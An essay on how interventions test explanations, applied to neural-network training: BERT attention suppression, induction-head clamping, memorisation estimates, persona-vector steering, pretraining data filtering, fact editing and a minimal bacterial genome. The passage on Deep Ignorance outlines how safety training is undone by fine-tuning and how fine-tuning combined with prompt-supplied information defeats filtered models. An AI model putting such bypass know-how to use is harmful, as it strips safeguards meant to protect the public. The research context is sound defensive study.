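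Hacking meant this as an argument for believing in electrons, but not for believing any particular theory of them, since physicists with different theories can use the same equipment. Joseph Priestley's experiments in the 1770s show why the distinction matters. Priestley believed that things release a substance called phlogiston when they burn. He produced a gas that he took to be air with its phlogiston removed, and found that candles burned brighter and mice lived longer in it than in ordinary air. The gas was oxygen, and phlogiston doesn't exist. His experiments were good evidence that he had produced something real, but they gave little support to his account of what it was.

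### How an intervention can mislead

When an intervention changes more than one thing, its result can be attributed to the wrong change. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of watering a plant with a high-pressure hose, which also damages the plant. A gardener who does this may conclude that water stunts growth. OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, so the effect of one could similarly be mistaken for the effect of the other.

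The description of a change can also be too coarse. Giving a plant a whole season's water on the last day has a very different effect from spreading the same amount over several months, so "How much difference does water make?" has no single answer until someone specifies the timing.

When parts compensate for one another, intervening on one of them may show no effect even though it matters. If a room has two heaters, each able to keep it warm on its own, switching off either one leaves the room warm. Someone who tests them separately will conclude that neither heats the room, and will discover the mistake only by switching off both. A thermostat can also hide an effect. If we open a window, the room may stay at 20 degrees because the boiler now runs for half of each hour instead of a third, so anyone who measured only the temperature would miss the window's effect.

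A treatment can also work for a different reason than the theory behind it gives. Suppose that 60% of patients recover when doctors give them a new drug and 40% recover with no treatment. If 60% also recover on sugar pills, the improvement comes from taking a pill, not from the drug. This violates Woodward's second condition, because treating patients affects their recovery by a route that bypasses the drug. Patients may still benefit, and doctors have often used remedies that worked before anyone knew why, but the result doesn't support the theory that led someone to develop the drug.

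### Removing transistors one at a time

Even a flawless intervention can teach us very little. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed each of the simulated processor's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

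Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385, or 11%, each stopped one or two games when removed. A researcher who found this pattern in a brain might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call such a finding grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and none is specific to any one game.

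In a simulation, researchers can remove one transistor and leave everything else as it was, so these experiments meet Woodward's conditions about as well as any experiment could. The causal claims are also true, since Donkey Kong doesn't start without certain transistors. But the claims are shallow in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, because they probably wouldn't hold for a fourth game. Someone who knows that a transistor belongs to a circuit for adding numbers can work out how removing it would affect other programs too.

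Observation was also misleading. Jonas and Kording show five transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none was directly related to it.

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the processor had been repeating a single operation, such as the same sum. Researchers can seldom arrange this in a brain, and a brain's healthy regions may also take over from damaged ones. They concede that a processor differs from a brain in many ways, but point out that it has far fewer parts, only one type of transistor and no randomness, which should all make it easier to analyse.

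### Planning an intervention that could fail

To test a theory by intervening, its supporters need to predict what specific changes will do, not just that some part matters. For example, their theory might be that a boiler starts whenever the sensor reads below the temperature on the dial. With the dial at 20 and the room at 22, cooling the sensor to 19 should start the boiler, but cooling it to 21 should not. Warming the sensor in a cold room should stop the boiler. These predictions cover starting the boiler, stopping it, and a change too small to have an effect, so the supporters can't claim success just because something happened.

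They should also make the same change in more than one way. If cold air on the sensor works as well as ice, the result probably doesn't depend on meltwater. Holding a room-temperature stone against the sensor serves as a control, like the sugar pill, because it shows whether touching the thermostat is enough to start the boiler. They can also toss a coin to decide the order of the trials, and check that the fuel supply and the timer stay the same throughout.

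## Intervening on a training run

Researchers change training runs for two reasons. Some want to test an explanation, so they change one factor and check whether the outcome changes as the explanation implies. This can be a good experiment even if it produces a model nobody would want to use. Others want to avoid a bad outcome and don't mind which of several changes prevents it. OpenAI changed the reward and the data together to get rid of goblins, which was sensible for that purpose but a poor experiment on where the goblins came from.

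### Controls for each kind of change

An experimenter can change the data, the objective or the network's activations, and can choose when to make each change. Changing the data is the least direct intervention. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) points out that most methods of making AI systems behave as intended work by shaping the training data, which determines a model's internal structure only indirectly. Changing activations is more direct, but the experimenter has to know what to look for inside the network.

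Every experiment needs a control run that is identical except for the intervention, and each run should be repeated with several random seeds. It also needs a sham change, like a placebo in a drug trial, that disturbs training about as much as the real change but doesn't alter the factor under study.

| What changes | Real change | Sham change |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Remove documents about dangerous viruses | Remove as many documents about other biology |
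| Objective | Penalise one pattern of attention | Penalise an unrelated pattern equally strongly |
| Activations | Add a vector that represents flattery | Add a random vector of the same length |
| Timing | Apply a penalty for the first 3,000 steps | Apply it for 3,000 steps later on |

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses random vectors in this way, although on finished models. It compares each vector that should make a model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) with ten random vectors of the same strength. Some of the vectors came from asking the model to play a critical role and weren't designed to reduce sycophancy, but they did about as well as those that were. So a vector that beats the random ones may not be the only direction in the network that affects the trait.

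### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

BERT learns by predicting hidden words in sentences. During training, some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. If "nests" is hidden in "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may attend to "ugly", which describes "nests", and another to "builds", which has "nests" as its object. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) tested whether BERT's grammatical ability depends on this syntactic attention.

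They measured the ability with BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In each of three ordinary runs with different seeds, syntactic attention appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, and BLiMP scores rose soon afterwards. That order suggests the ability depends on the attention, but something else could have caused both. And among the 25 finished copies of BERT that Sellam and colleagues trained, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar.

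Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

new loss = original loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

With a positive λ, training suppresses syntactic attention, and with a negative λ it promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Training | Loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppression throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
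| Promotion throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppression for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The sudden rise in grammatical ability never happened under constant suppression. The gap grew from 7 points to 13 by 300,000 steps. With three seeds, however, each gap is a little less than twice its standard error, so its true size is uncertain.

The suppressed models also had a higher loss, but there is evidence that this doesn't explain their poor grammar. The promoted models had an even higher loss, yet they did as well on BLiMP as the ordinary ones. They were in effect a sham control, because they were trained with the same kind of term.

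The interventions don't rule out every alternative explanation. Grammatically linked words tend to be close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words, and models trained with it did attend to them less. Penalising attention to unlinked words at the same distances would show whether syntax or closeness matters, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing this. They accept that they may have changed something closely associated with syntactic attention instead of the attention itself. In their favour, whenever they changed the timing of syntactic attention, grammatical ability still rose after it appeared.

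The suppressed models still scored well above chance, so the result also doesn't mean that all grammar depends on syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues think that a model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the grammar. They also suggest that syntactic attention only has to reach a certain threshold. If so, the 25 finished copies may all have passed it, which would explain why having more syntactic attention made no difference.

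Earlier researchers had removed specialised heads from finished models and found that performance fell. Chen and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a network may come to rely on a part it could have done without if that part had never formed. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to a single class of image. These neurons seemed promising for interpreting networks until experiments that intervened on training showed that they were left over from an early stage of training and harmed performance.

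The effect of suppressing syntactic attention also depended on when the suppression ended. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the model, although the advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps. While it was suppressed, the models began to learn a different strategy at around 6,000 steps, apparently one that relied on more distant words. When Chen and colleagues ended the suppression in the middle of that change, the resulting models were worse than when they ended it earlier or later.

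### What an induction circuit needs in order to form

An induction circuit continues a pattern by finding an earlier example of it. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and now reaches "Ms" again, the circuit predicts "Okafor". The circuit needs attention heads in two layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of "Okafor" also records that "Ms" came before it. In the later layer, an induction head at the second "Ms" uses that information to find "Okafor" and copies it to the output.

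Researchers think induction heads help with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites as evidence that removing induction heads from small networks weakens their in-context learning, and that the heads appear abruptly in training just as in-context learning improves sharply.

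In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why the circuit forms so suddenly. They trained networks with two layers of eight attention heads on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for pictures of handwritten characters. The right answer is 0, the label that followed the first A. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the networks couldn't memorise them. The networks soon reached 50% accuracy by guessing between the two labels in the sequence, stayed there for a long time, and then rose to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

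Removing heads from the finished network was not very informative. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. With all the second-layer heads except the strongest switched off, the network still reached 98% accuracy, so the heads were redundant. Singh and colleagues then trained networks in which only one second-layer head worked from the start. All of them learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads speed up learning but aren't necessary for it.

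To find out what the circuit was waiting for, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They held one part of the circuit at its ideal behaviour from the first step of training and let the rest learn. A simplified version of their toy model shows the reasoning. Suppose a network's output is the product abc, which should equal 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The gradient for a is

−(1 − abc) × bc

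If a, b and c all start at 0.1, a rises at a rate of 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If we hold b and c at 1, a rises at a rate of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is about 90 times as fast. When all three have to grow together, their small values slow each other's growth, so the loss barely moves for a long time and then falls quickly. When only one has to grow, the loss falls smoothly from the start. So if the loss still drops suddenly after clamping, that is a sign that at least two parts are still slowing each other down.

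| What they clamped | How the rest learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A sudden change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head's work | A sudden change lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying the label | A short delay, then a sudden change lasting about 50,000 |
| The previous-token head's work and copying | Almost smoothly |
| Everything except copying | Smoothly |

They concluded that three parts have to develop together. One carries information about the previous token forward, one matches the current token to it, and one copies the answer. Researchers had already suspected the first two, but most had assumed copying was easy.

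This explanation also accounts for how the data affect when the circuit forms. The whole circuit formed later when Singh and colleagues used more kinds of character or more labels. Clamping showed that more characters slowed the matching but not the copying, while more labels did the reverse. An explanation of which part each change will delay is deeper, in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, than an explanation that harder data simply cause a delay.

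Singh and colleagues also tracked the parts through a training run without intervening. In that run, copying seemed to appear as suddenly as the other parts, and the curves did not show that it was a single part that could learn smoothly.

Clamping can give misleading results. When Singh and colleagues fixed the first layer by giving it the weights of a finished network, the second layer learned much faster if that network had started from the same seed. Networks with different seeds put the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so with a different seed the second layer had to learn where to find it. Testing only the matching seed would have overstated how much a working first layer helps. Singh and colleagues fixed the activations instead, but clamping the first layer this way still made the task a little easier than normal, because it kept apart two pieces of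 information that usually overlap.

These networks were tiny and took about seven minutes to train on a 2018 laptop. Biderman and colleagues cite findings that in-context learning can fade later in training and that language models rely less on induction heads as they memorise a task. It is too early to assume that the same three parts determine the timing in a large language model.

### Measuring the effect of seeing a passage

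Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying one out. A training run presents passages in random order, which is nearly as good as an experiment for finding out how much of each passage a model memorises. In their study of memorisation in Pythia, Lesci and colleagues used this random order to estimate how much training on a passage raises a model's probability for it.

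Comparing the probability before and after won't answer this, because the model is getting better at all text. Nor will comparing the passage with text the model never trained on, since the passage may have been easier from the start. Lesci and colleagues combine the two comparisons in a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Here is an example with invented log-probabilities, where a number closer to zero means a higher probability:

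| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages the model trained on in between | −5,000 | −4,900 | +100 |
| Passages it never trained on | −5,050 | −4,980 | +70 |

The effect of training on the passages is 100 − 70 = 30. The first row alone would have given 100, and the "After" column alone would have given 80.

The method assumes that, without training on the first group of passages, the model would have improved on them as much as on the second group. Shuffling the data makes this plausible, and the two groups don't have to be equally difficult. The method also assumes that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. Earlier copies of a passage in the data would distort the estimate, so Lesci and colleagues used Pythia models trained on deduplicated data. The estimate applies to the run that actually took place, but it measures the average effect for a group of passages,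 not the effect for a single passage.

Lesci and colleagues studied memorisation without new training runs, using only the probabilities that saved checkpoints gave to about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 others. Early in training, when the learning rate was high, models memorised passages strongly and then forgot many of them. By the end of their first pass through the data, they remembered the most recent passages best. Lesci and colleagues suggest putting text that a model should learn from but not memorise near the beginning of training.

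They think that large updates early in training overwrite what the model has just learned, while the small updates near the end leave it intact. That is plausible, but the learning rate fell during these runs, so the passages seen late in training were mostly the ones seen at a low learning rate. Separating the effect of timing from that of the learning rate would take an intervention, such as a run with a constant learning rate.

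### Preventing a trait with a persona vector

To avert a bad outcome, a developer needs a change that works and does little harm. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes one for fine-tuning. It uses the same persona vectors that can forecast a shift in a trait. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The Decoder reports that the researchers tested it on two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama.

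In this method, called preventative steering, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stop adding it when training ends. A model with one learned number, w, shows why this could work. Suppose w starts at 0, the activation along the vector is w + c, where c is the steering, and the loss is (w + c − 3)². Without steering, w rises to 3 and the finished model has the trait. If c is 3, the loss is already zero, so w stays at 0 and the trait is gone once the steering is removed. If c is 2, w rises to 1 and some of the trait remains. If c is 5, w falls to −2, and the finished model is pushed in the opposite direction.

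Anthropic reported that preventative steering limited the unwanted shifts with little or no loss of general ability, as measured by MMLU. Suppressing the trait after training also worked but made the models less capable. The success of preventative steering is better evidence that the vector affects the trait than a correct forecast would be. To show that the vector's direction matters, developers would still need training runs with random vectors of the same length.

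A general test such as MMLU can also miss important side effects. A sycophancy vector might overlap with the model's willingness to follow instructions, so steering with it could change how the model responds to harmful requests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) checks for this by measuring how often models comply with such requests at each steering strength. It compares the steered models with models fine-tuned on the same data without steering. Comparing them with the original model instead would mix the effects of fine-tuning with those of steering.

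### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can also prevent a model from learning something by removing it from the pretraining data. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that existing safety training has difficulty withstanding more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning meant to undo it. They expected dangerous knowledge to be much harder to obtain from a model that had never learned it.

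*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list. The stronger version removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. For the final stage, a weaker version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which removed about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

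For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on the unfiltered data. They repeated some documents for the filtered models so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Otherwise, the filtered models might have learned less simply because they had trained less. In the weaker version, the researchers also replaced the removed documents with ones that contained listed terms but that the classifier had approved. This kept the amount of science about the same, much as a good sham change would.

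The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best existing defences could withstand. This supports the idea that the knowledge had come from the removed documents, because a model that had only learned to suppress it should have recovered it quickly.

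But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Training a model to scramble its own activations on harmful text helped with this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. The models were also fairly weak, with the unfiltered one getting only about half of the four-option questions right. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology that remained. Filters can also have unexpected effects. OpenAI found that filtering DALL·E 2's training images made some models produce more images of men.

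A developer has to choose filtering or preventative steering before the relevant stage of training begins, so neither is the mid-run correction that Biderman and colleagues have in mind. Chen and colleagues came closer when they lifted their penalty partway through a run. Their results suggest that a developer would have to know what the model was learning at that point, because a correction at the wrong moment could make things worse.

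### Locating a fact and editing it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and others developed a method called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted its representation of the subject so that it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations in one place at a time. The places that brought back the right answer were mostly in the middle layers, so they edited the weights there to change what the model said.

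In 2023, Peter Hase and others found that tracing a fact did not show which layer was best to edit. They could often change a fact by editing layers where tracing had found little, and the strength of the tracing result was almost unrelated to whether an edit would succeed. The tracing may still have been correct about how the model recalls the fact. Similarly, putting ice on a thermostat's sensor shows that the temperature reading controls the boiler, but someone who wants a cooler room can turn the dial instead.

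Some knowledge may not be stored in any particular part of a model. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Huang and others, who could not trace memorised text to particular weights, even though the model had learned it word for word. More than half of the interventions that made the model produce memorised words relied only on parts that it uses for language in general. This may be why attempts to make a model forget a passage often make it worse at everything else.

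Phillip Guo and others had more success in 2024. They looked for the components that retrieve facts about a subject, judging them by what they compute and not just by their effect on the final answer. Edits confined to these components held up better when the researchers asked the question in a different format, and were harder to reverse with further training.

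## What a successful design shows about a theory

Researchers who edit one fact in a finished model can leave almost everything else as it is, whereas a designer starts with only a list of requirements. Suppose a flat loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for each degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. Given a 5-kilowatt boiler, we can predict that the flat can stay 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 degrees warmer than outside. A designer works in the opposite direction, from the required result to what will produce it. To keep the flat at 20 degrees when it is −10 outside, the designer needs a boiler of 30 × 0.2 = 6 kilowatts.

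Mathematicians call this an inverse problem. If f is the process that turns a recipe into a result, prediction means calculating f(recipe), and design means solving

f(recipe) = specification

A design problem may have several solutions. With thicker walls that lose only 0.15 kilowatts per degree, a 4.5-kilowatt boiler would be enough. A problem may also have no solution. For example, no boiler can keep the flat at 20 degrees when it is 35 outside. A theory that shows this can save people from searching for a design that doesn't exist.

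The engineer is calculating for a building that doesn't exist yet, so the theory has to hold where nobody has taken measurements. Because people will live in the building, the theory also has to cover side effects that someone forecasting the temperature could ignore. Sealing every gap in the walls would save heat, but the trapped moisture might cause mould.

### Knowing things by making them

In 1710 the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico argued that we fully know only what we have made. He thought we can be certain about geometry because we made up its definitions, but that only God fully knows nature, having made it. The sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" was on the physicist Richard Feynman's blackboard when he died in 1988.

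Feynman's sentence implies that we must be able to create something to understand it, while Vico came closer to saying that creating it is enough. Taken literally, both claims have counterexamples. Astronomers understand fairly well why stars shine but can't make one, and bakers made bread rise for thousands of years without knowing that yeast is alive. By "create", Feynman probably meant working out results for himself.

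Organic chemists plan what they make, so their successes show more about their theories than the bakers' did. The philosopher William Goodwin describes how they use theory to plan the synthesis of complicated molecules. They can start from the molecule they want and ask which simpler molecules would turn into it through a known type of reaction. Then they ask the same about each of those, until they reach chemicals they can buy. To choose a route, they have to judge how each reaction will go in a molecule where nobody has tried it, and whether it will damage other parts of that molecule.

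Kieval and Westerblad, in *Deep Learning as Method-Learning*, argue that people can understand how to build something without being able to explain it. They call this pragmatic understanding, and their example is AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its designers knew that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third point, and they built the network so that the distances it learned would tend to follow this rule. AlphaFold2 shows that people can design a network without fully understanding how the finished version works. But its designers could explain why this feature should help, so the example doesn't show that they could have designed it without explanations.

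### A bacterium with as few genes as possible

Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016), in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, set out to build a cell so simple that biologists could work out what every gene does. They started from a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that lives on mammals. This genome had 901 genes and about 1,079,000 base pairs, the units of DNA. They designed shorter genomes, made the DNA chemically, and transplanted it into cells of a related species to see whether the cells would live and multiply in a nutrient-rich medium. There are 2⁹⁰¹, or about 10²⁷¹, ways to choose which genes to keep, so they couldn't try combinations at random.

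They divided each genome into eight segments, which let them test a new segment together with seven segments of the original genome. It took four designs to produce a living cell in which all eight segments were new:

| Design | Base pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 483,000 | Only one segment worked, and its cells grew poorly |
| Second | 544,000 | Every segment worked separately, but not all eight together |
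| Third | 575,000 | The cell lived only with a version of the original fifth segment |
| Fourth | 531,000 | The complete genome worked |

### Why the early designs failed

For the first design, Hutchison and colleagues combined published knowledge about genes with experiments that disrupted genes by inserting pieces of DNA at random. If a cell survived the disruption of a gene, they considered the gene dispensable. They deleted 440 genes.

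A design like this works only if the deletions are harmless together. If each of 440 deletions independently had a 99% chance of being harmless, the chance that all of them were harmless would be 0.99⁴⁴⁰, or about 1.2%. The first design agreed with the final one on about three-quarters of the genes. That wasn't nearly enough to produce a living cell, though it might be a respectable score for predictions about individual genes.

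To find the mistake, Hutchison and colleagues disrupted genes again and let the surviving cells grow together for more than 40 generations. A small disadvantage adds up over that time. If most cells divide every 60 minutes and one type takes 66, its share of the population falls by a factor of about 12 in 40 generations. The team compared the disrupted genes they found before and after this growth, and identified 240 essential genes, 432 dispensable ones and 229 "quasi-essential" ones, which a cell can survive without but needs in order to grow well. Their earlier data came from cells that hadn't grown for this long, so many quasi-essential genes had looked dispensable.

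Two kinds of evidence had misleadingly suggested that four of these genes were unnecessary. Existing records described them as importing sugars, and cells had survived the disruption of each one. The genes actually import nucleosides, which cells use to make DNA and RNA, and after the long growth the team found no cells in which any of the four was disrupted.

The second design kept the quasi-essential genes, and every segment now worked with the rest of the original genome, which supported the team's diagnosis. But the complete genome failed because the team had removed one gene of a pair from one segment and its partner from another. If either of two genes can do an essential job, a cell survives the loss of one but not of both.

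To find these pairs, the team mixed new and original segments until some combinations produced living cells. They chose a cell with four new segments and disrupted its genes again. Some genes that had been dispensable in the original cell had become essential or quasi-essential, presumably because their partners were gone. The team identified 26 genes they might need to restore. Redundancy also helps explain why an older proposal for a minimal set, the 256 genes shared by two bacteria, was too small. Two species may do the same essential job with different genes, which a list of shared genes would omit.

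Biologists already knew that such pairs existed. The 2022 review *Bacterial genome reductions* traces the discovery of some in *E. coli* to work published in 2002. But Hutchison and colleagues couldn't determine which genes to keep just by knowing that redundancy is common.

### What the finished cell left unexplained

The fourth design produced a cell called JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes. Hutchison and colleagues did not know exactly what 149 of them did. For 84, they knew only the general type of protein the gene produced, such as one that moves something across the cell's membrane. They had no idea what the other 65 did. They had found a set of genes that could keep a cell alive, but they hadn't achieved their larger aim of knowing what every gene in the cell did.

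The design also had side effects. The new cell took about 180 minutes to divide, compared with 60 for the original, and often had an irregular shape. *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell* (Pelletier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the original cells as round and about 0.4 micrometres wide. Some of the new cells grew into branching filaments or forms at least 10 micrometres across.

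Pelletier and colleagues found that a version of the cell with 19 more genes had a nearly normal shape. Those genes included a group of three, two of which biologists already knew to be involved in cell division. The researchers expected that restoring this group to the minimal cell would be enough to make its shape nearly normal, but it wasn't. Removing the group from the cell with 19 extra genes left that cell's shape nearly normal.

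They then systematically added and removed genes until they found seven that gave the minimal cell a normal shape. When they left out any one of the seven, the irregular shapes came back. Two of the seven were the known division genes, four had unknown functions, and one produced an enzyme that acts on an unknown substance. The group of three was probably unnecessary in the cell with 19 extra genes because other genes compensated for its loss. So the researchers could restore the cell's normal shape before they could explain how the seven genes produced it.

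Biologists have since suggested functions for many of the 149 unexplained genes. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) asked what jobs a cell needs done, as an engineer would. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have proposed functions for several dozen genes, including ones that may deactivate toxic by-products or remove damaged proteins. That left 50 to 60 protein-coding genes with no predicted function.

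Mushegian and colleagues searched for similarities between 56 of the remaining proteins and better-known ones, partly by comparing shapes predicted by AlphaFold. They found informative similarities for 16. One of these proteins might import a sugar that the cell has the genes to process but no known way to take in. Biologists still have to test these computational predictions.

Six of the 16 resemble proteins that help other bacteria defend themselves, which is puzzling because the cell lives in a parasite-free medium. Some of the genes may seem necessary only because inserting DNA into them also disturbs neighbouring genes. That would violate Woodward's condition that an intervention must not affect the outcome by another route. But Mushegian and colleagues say such disturbance can't explain all six.

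### The Wright brothers' tables

The Wright brothers designed an aeroplane before there was a good theory of how wings work. Biderman and colleagues, who cite the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, recount that early designers relied largely on trial and error. The Wrights instead measured the forces on model wings in a wind tunnel and put the results in tables. In modern notation, the lift on a wing is

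lift = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the aircraft's speed and S is the area of the wing. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. If C is 0.6 and the air's density is 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, an aircraft that weighs 3,300 newtons and flies at 13 metres per second needs a wing area of

S = 2 × 3,300 / (1.2 × 13² × 0.6) = 54 square metres

A table gives C only for wings like those that someone has measured. Aerodynamic theory later made it possible to calculate C for wings that nobody had built. For a thin, flat, well-shaped wing at a small angle, Ludwig Prandtl's theory gives approximately

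C = 2πα / (1 + 2/A)

where α is the angle in radians and A is the wing's length divided by its average width. At an angle of 5 degrees, a wing six times as long as it is wide has a C of about 0.41, and one twelve times as long as it is wide has a C of about 0.47. The theory also explains the difference. Air flows round the tips from below the wing to above it, which reduces the lift, and this matters less on a longer wing. Anyone who knows that the formula assumes smooth flow can also see why it fails when a steep angle makes the air break away from the wing.

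Biderman and colleagues think that flight became a predictable engineering discipline only once it had this kind of theory. That may understate the value of the tables, which were enough to design an aircraft whose wings resembled the models. But designers who wanted wings very different from the models needed either more measurements or a theory.

### Telling a design from a search

The main weakness of design as a test is that people can meet a specification by searching. Breeders made greyhounds fast long before anyone knew about genes. In directed evolution, chemists randomly mutate the gene for an enzyme, keep the variants that work best and repeat the process, often without knowing why those variants work better. Automated searches can find good settings for AI models in a similar way. Such a success supports the assumptions behind the search, such as that fast dogs tend to have fast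 puppies, but not any particular theory of what makes a dog fast.

The number of attempts helps to distinguish a design based on a good theory from a lucky guess. Suppose a recipe chosen at random has a 1% chance of meeting a specification, and one based on a good theory has a 50% chance. Success on the first attempt is then 50 times as probable with the theory as without it. But someone guessing at random has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, so success within 300 attempts would be almost no evidence that they had a theory.

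We also have to count the trials that went into the theory. Hutchison and colleagues needed only four designs, so they were not guessing. But much of their knowledge came from disrupting genes at tens of thousands of places, which showed which genes mattered but not why. They also tried something closer to a pure search, removing genes step by step. One of the resulting strains had lost 255 genes and still grew about as fast as the original. They gave up this approach because redesigning whole segments was quicker, so the success of their design doesn't show that a search would have failed.

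How people respond to a failure is informative too, because someone guided by a theory should be able to trace the failure to a wrong assumption, correct it and predict what will improve. Hutchison and colleagues did this when they realised that a gene isn't necessarily dispensable just because a cell survives its disruption. But they had help from a search through mutations when cells with one segment of the second design grew very slowly. After several days, patches of faster-growing cells appeared, with mutations that had partly repaired the fault. With further work, the team found that they had mistakenly deleted a promoter, a stretch of DNA that a cell needs to switch on a gene.

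A good theory should also let people design for a new specification without starting again. Hutchison and colleagues rearranged an eighth of the original genome so that genes with related jobs were next to each other, and the cell grew about as well as before. They also rewrote three essential genes in the style of *E. coli*, using different DNA sequences for the same proteins. The cells grew normally, which the team hadn't expected, so they learned something new about genomes rather than confirming a theory they already held.

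An outsider can make the test harder by choosing the new specification. Hutchison and colleagues would have known where to start if asked for a cell that could live on a sugar other than glucose, because they had deleted 34 genes for using foods of that kind. But they would have had to search for a way to make a minimal cell with a normal shape.

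## Designing training to produce a chosen property

Developers can already design a family of neural networks so that the best learning rate for a small one is close to the best for a large one. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training, and a bad choice can ruin a run. Trying dozens of learning rates on a very large model would cost too much, so developers want to find the best one on a small model and copy it to the large one. Researchers call this hyperparameter transfer.

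### A learning rate that works at every width

A network's width is the number of values that each layer passes to the next. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate depends on the width. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate changed by a factor of about ten. The learning rate that was best for the narrowest network worked very badly in the widest.

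A tiny network shows why. It has one input, x, and two layers of n weights, U and V, and its output is

f(x) = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ)x

The usual method starts with random weights, with a typical size of 1 for each U and 1/√n for each V. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about 1 at any width. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds sU to V and sV to U, where s depends on the error. The new sum contains s(U₁² + … + Uₙ²). Squares can't cancel, so this term is about s times n. If s is 0.1 and x is 1, a single step changes the output by about 26 at width 256 and about 819 at width 8,192.

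If a developer used a much lower learning rate for the whole of the wide network, some parts would hardly learn. The layer that turns words into numbers, for example, changes by the same amount at each step whatever the width, so the lower rate would make its changes too small.

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, instead scales each layer separately, so that a step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. In the example, μP starts each V at a typical size of 1/n, divides V's learning rate by n, and multiplies U's learning rate by n. Two sums of squares now contribute about s each, so the output changes by about 0.2 at either width.

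Developers usually train language models with Adam, a more elaborate learning rule than gradient descent. For Adam, μP has these rules:

| Weights | Variance at the start | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Independent of width | Independent of width |
| Hidden layers | Proportional to 1/width | Proportional to 1/width |
| Output layer | Proportional to 1/width² | Proportional to 1/width |

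A developer who goes from a width of 256 to 4,096 therefore divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by 16. The developer still has to find one overall number by trial and error, but can do so on the narrow network.

### Tuning GPT-3 with a model 168 times smaller

Yang and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters and copied the best to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The tuning took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. Training failed when they copied settings without μP.

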